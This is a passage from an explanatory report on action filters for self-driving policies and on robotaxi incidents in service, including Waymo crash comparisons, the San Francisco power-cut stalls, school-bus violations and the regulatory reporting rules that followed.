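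Developers can also keep a formal guarantee and check whether its assumptions still hold. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues describes a method by Fulton and Platzer in which a monitor compares recent movements with the filter's model. It can use several candidate models and remains provably safe if at least one of them is always correct. Fulton and Platzer tested it on adaptive cruise control, where a car follows another at a set distance. City traffic would need far more candidates, and developers would find it hard to show that one of them was correct.

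The filter's rules may change too. A policy trained with the looser RSS values would have learned to follow at 22 metres at 20 m/s. If a regulator then required the cautious values, the filter would hold the car back at 56.5 metres, and the policy would keep choosing actions that close the gap. It could then drive worse than a policy that had never followed so closely, just as the drone in the previous section lost about 10% of its score when the researchers added a filter after training.

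*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* addresses how to choose a good substitute in such cases. Dyna-Q learns from both simulated and real experience. The shield simulates safe continuations and uses them to update the policy's estimates near the current situation, rather than using a random or fixed fallback. In grid worlds, looking a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best path, and the method handled some changes after training without further learning. In the aborted merge, a shield like this might find that the car could merge if it accelerated first.

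### Whether the remedies serve the intended objective

Training with the filter mainly improves the score on the written objective. In the merge, a policy rewarded for progress would learn that a rejected attempt loses time, so it would speed up first or wait for a larger gap. The drivers around it also benefit because the car brakes less often, but only as a by-product of saving time. The policy is still not rewarded for giving the driver behind it more than the required 56.5 metres.

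Looking further ahead can even make the driving worse by the intended objective. In the earlier junction example, the filter left the car two options. Stopping in the box scored 10 on the written objective and −8 on the intended one, while waiting scored 4 on both. A shield that chose between them at random would average −2 on the intended objective. A shield that looked ahead and picked the option with the highest written score would always stop in the box and get −8. If the written objective were correct, looking ahead would help, because the shield would always wait.

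Adapting the filter is the most direct way to help the people affected, because they want the car to avoid collisions on ice whether or not collisions are part of its reward. But it only helps with the failures specified in the filter. A filter that becomes less certain on ice will also require larger gaps, block more merges and hold up more traffic. Kwon and colleagues' method learns how the surface affects the robot's movement, but an equivalent for a car could account for the delay to traffic behind the car only if it also measured that delay.

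## Observations of robotaxis in service: crashes, obstruction and their causes

Robotaxis in service meet real queues, ambulances and school buses, but researchers outside the companies can't switch off a car's filter or change its objective. Public agencies record some of what happens, though they record crashes much more carefully than obstruction.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, published an independent comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. They had 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The study covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million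 miles without a driver and people drove about 222 billion miles in the same places.

The two sets of crash reports were not directly comparable, because companies had to report incidents as minor as a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore removed duplicate reports and incidents in which the automation was off, then judged from the damage and injuries whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of the remaining 736 crashes, across all companies, 22% met that standard. Sixty-four of those involved a driverless Waymo, or about 1.3 per million miles, which implies a human rate of about 4. Chance could change a count of 64 by about a quarter in either direction, far too little to explain the difference. The results for individual cities are less certain, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco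 and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's own figures cover more driving and show larger reductions. Through June 2026, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 in its human benchmark. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The benchmark excludes freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and adjusts for unreported injury crashes. These choices may help explain why Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two analyses also count different crashes over different years, so both may be right.

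*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed version of the comparison by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a preprint that reviews such comparisons, reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. All these studies count crashes regardless of fault, but liability insurance claims, which take fault into account, also show reductions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among drivers in general. The reductions were almost as large when compared with drivers of the newest cars.

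None of these figures isolates the effect of an action filter, if Waymo uses one. A car may crash less because a filter blocks dangerous actions, because its sensors cover every direction, or because it has no human driver who could be tired or drunk.

Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than its benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which make up about half of all its injury crashes. The published counts do not separate front-to-rear crashes in which a Waymo hits the car ahead from those in which another driver hits the Waymo from behind. If most are of the second kind, a rule that keeps the Waymo far enough from the car in front can't prevent them, and it matters how often the Waymo brakes unexpectedly.

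The comparison also leaves out some of the harm that unexpected braking can cause. To match police records, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car. This excludes a crash in which a Waymo stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide without touching it.

### The San Francisco power cut

San Francisco's fire and transport agencies logged driverless cars that got in the way of their crews in 2022 and 2023, when Cruise also operated in the city, and the problem has continued since. Dealing with a car that blocks them takes firefighters away from the emergency. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of several city departments, describes the steps. Firefighters first try to direct the car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's speaker system. If staff can't move the car remotely, the company may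 let a firefighter drive it away.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Some Waymos stopped and failed to cross, while others stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them, as Fortune (2025) reported. Waymo later disclosed that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and that they stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on. People had to retrieve the others by hand, at least 63 times according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. (SFCTA also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure probably counts stops rather than cars.)

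Three cars obstructed the fire department. One blocked traffic at the substation fire, and firefighters had to move it to make room for more crews. Another stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. A third blocked the way to a building fire, although the city had twice messaged companies to avoid the area. SFMTA also lists seven reports of stalled Waymos blocking public transport, with one transit vehicle delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of one 53-minute call on hold.

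Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the delays to a backlog of requests for human help. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice before it goes.

Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 employees each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 80 a minute. Few cars wait long if 60 requests arrive each minute, but if 100 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an employee. Asking for help is sensible when one car is uncertain, but it works badly when the same event makes hundreds of cars uncertain at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were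 blocking others, so staff who handled each car separately might have struggled to clear the street.

Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., but the streets didn't clear immediately. The city received most reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment. It has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they can "navigate more decisively". It also told the city it had increased training for its hotline staff and now ranks problems by urgency. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators the company has per car. City supervisors doubted that the promised changes were enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

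### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymos in Austin repeatedly drove past such buses. In one case, the student who had just crossed was still in the road, according to a school district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

In its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars could drive on after stopping for a school bus. Its software includes features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A stopped car could therefore classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way. The features already existed, but they caused this behaviour only after an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict what other road users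 will do.

Both aims were reasonable, since people want a car to get out of a bus's way and to wait while children cross. The mistake was to rank the first above the second, and a rulebook can contain the same kind of error. Testing the software with the old predictions might never have revealed the mistake, because the two aims rarely or never conflicted until the predictions changed.

The narrow sense of "safe" is inadequate here. Waymo stated in its filing that no collisions had occurred and that the systems for detecting and avoiding people "remained fully functional" while its cars passed the buses. Even if that is true, a filter that checks only for collisions could have worked perfectly during every violation. The law makes drivers wait because a child may step out too late for anyone to stop.

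Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 to stop them prioritizing getting out of the way over waiting for a school bus. In December it announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles and linked 12 citations to the fault. But violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 incidents in Austin by late January, some of them after the update, and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the update.

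At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US transport accident investigator. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A better ranking of the car's priorities would not have helped unless the car could also reject a wrong answer.

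Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* (CBS News) reports Waymo's statement that human drivers illegally passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year in Austin, where its own cars had done so about two dozen times. People drive far more than Waymo does there, so the totals are weak evidence of who is safer. A fair comparison would need the number of times each kind of driver encountered a stopped school bus.

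### A child struck near a school

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. She had left a queued car and crossed quickly in front of it, according to the NTSB findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

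This defends how the car reacted, but NHTSA is also investigating whether it had shown "appropriate caution" beforehand, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A small difference in speed could have mattered a great deal. At constant braking, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes as much distance as stopping completely from

$$\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx 16\ \text{mph}.$$

If the child had appeared at the same distance in front of a car travelling at 15 mph, the same braking would have stopped it before it reached her. This is a rough estimate, because the speeds are approximate and a slower car would have arrived at a different moment. The car chose its speed before the child appeared. A filter with a strict rule for places where pedestrians may be hidden could have required a lower speed. Without such a rule, the speed depends on how heavily the objective weights caution near a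 school.

### More assertive driving

People have often complained that robotaxis are too cautious, for example when they make the long pauses that Cruise and Waymo attributed to safety in 2023. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo's cars had become more assertive. The earlier example of a car that crosses a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck comes from that article.

A developer could make such a change without loosening the limits on collisions, since passing the truck and waiting behind it may both satisfy the filter's distance rules. The developer would also have to relax any absolute rule against crossing the line. Waymo's cars may not work this way, but this kind of adjustment reduces obstruction and may bring new complaints.

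Complaints since the change have included cars that go when they should wait. In November 2026, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic (Woodard, 2026, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*). In its recall filing, Waymo attributes the autumn school-bus violations to a change in prediction. The timing of those violations and of incidents like the one in San Francisco does not by itself show that the more assertive driving style contributed to them.

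Crash statistics do not yet show whether assertive driving leads to more crashes. The IIHS comparison ends in 2024, and Waymo's figures combine all its driverless miles up to June 2026. About a third of those miles date from the first half of 2026, judging by the total through December 2025 that *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites. Researchers would need separate crash rates for each period, adjusted for where the cars drove.

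Waymo faces a similar choice about how often its cars should request remote confirmation. If they request it less often at dark traffic lights, fewer will block junctions in the next power cut, but staff will have fewer chances to catch mistakes. Staff can also introduce mistakes, as happened in the January school-bus case.

### What the stated causes support

The backlog in San Francisco explains how long the cars waited, but not why some of them waited in the middle of an intersection. Perhaps they sent their requests for help only after entering, or perhaps the software gave too little weight to keeping the intersection clear. According to Fortune, Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, called the stalls an operational management failure, apparently as opposed to a fault in the cars' software. His view fits the backlog but doesn't settle where the cars should have stopped.

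With the right logs, a developer could go through the possible causes in order:

1. Check whether the car was waiting for an answer from remote staff.
2. Compare the policy's proposed action with the action the car carried out. If the policy proposed to go and the car stayed, a filter or a fallback stopped it.
3. If the policy itself proposed to stay, correct any errors in what the sensors reported and run the decision again. If it now proposes to go, perception was at fault.
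4. If it still proposes to stay, look at the predictions of other drivers, then at the objective and the training.

Outsiders rarely have such logs. The steps also assume that the car has a separate policy and filter, but Waymo does not mention an action filter in the recall filing or its account of the power cut. The "features" in the filing could be hand-written rules, terms in a score or parts of a trained network.

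The school-bus explanation deserves more weight than Waymo's account of the power cut because it appears in a regulatory filing, identifies the software release and describes a mechanism that the regulator can check. Waymo gave its account of the power cut in a blog post, although it made similar statements to city and state officials. The two kinds of school-bus violation also show that an explanation can be true of some incidents but not of others that look identical.

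Reports of some 2026 cases give much less detail. During a shooting in Austin, a Waymo blocked an ambulance until a police officer drove the car away. Waymo said the car had begun a U-turn to clear the road, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*. The head of the local ambulance service said that the first crew arrived within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the car had affected any patient. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a case with no reported emergency, in which a driver waited 50 minutes behind two Waymos at an intersection before calling the police.

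The table groups these cases by the harm involved and gives the cause that the published evidence supports.

| Case | Kind of harm | Cause that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Illegal and dangerous | Wrong order of priorities, which a change in prediction exposed |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Illegal and dangerous | Wrong answer from remote staff |
| Child struck in Santa Monica | Injury; legality under investigation | Not established |
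| Police holding back traffic, November 2026 | Potentially dangerous | Not established |
| Fire crews and ambulance, power cut | Obstruction of emergency services | Wait for remote help |
| Ambulance at the Austin shooting | Obstruction of emergency services | Not established |
| Other traffic in the power cut | Obstruction only | Mostly a wait for remote help |
| Two Waymos at a green light | Obstruction only | Not established |

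The autumn school-bus violations come closest to a misspecified objective, because the software ranked two actions in the wrong order. The power-cut stalls look more like a fallback that works for one car but not for a fleet. There is no public evidence that an action filter of the kind researchers study caused the car to stop in any of these cases. The cases support the claim that avoiding collisions is not enough for safe driving in the broad sense, but they don't show how often filters cause obstruction.

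### What regulators count

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. NHTSA can also investigate behaviour that has not caused a crash, as it did with the school buses. In its July 2026 letter on emergency scenes, NHTSA called the failure to detect and respond to them a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases". That term covers failures of both detection and response, so we cannot tell from it which component was at fault.

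California's new rules require companies to report miles travelled, system failures, hard braking and vehicle immobilisations as well as crashes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Since 1 July 2026, police can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see an apparent traffic violation, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington (2026). There can therefore be an official record of a driverless car illegally passing a school bus even if nobody is hurt.

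The rules on emergencies address several of the problems from the power cut. Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, whereas one dispatcher's call in December 2025 lasted 53 minutes. Local officials can declare an area closed to driverless cars, and companies must, within two minutes of the message, direct their cars to leave. If they do not comply, the state can restrict or suspend their permits. But a company can comply and still have a car stuck in the area, because a car that is waiting for a remote answer will stay there until someone gives it one or takes the wheel.

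Remote help is hard to assess. US Senator Markey investigated the practice and found that companies' policies and standards for remote assistants vary widely, and he asked NHTSA to look into them (Markey, 2026).

Cities may not see the obstruction data that companies submit. Waymo gave California's Public Utilities Commission detailed records of its cars' stops during the power cut but claimed they were confidential, so San Francisco could not check how long each stop lasted or whether it was near a fire station. From its own reports, the city identified 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo counted 1,593 stops over a similar period, about 38 for every incident the city identified. Some reports mentioned several cars, but most of the stops evidently never reached the city's records. SFMTA acknowledges that its staff put running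 services ahead of recording incidents.

A count of immobilised cars, even if public, would miss much of the harm to other people. Waymo's figure starts at two minutes, so it would not have included a 90-second stop, which could hold up an ambulance. A car can also cut in legally and make another driver brake without committing a violation or braking hard itself. The new reports cover only driverless cars, so they provide no human rate of obstruction for comparison. A city could compare robotaxis with human drivers by using cameras at the same junctions to record how often each group blocks the junction, how many of each pass through, and how long they delay everyone else.
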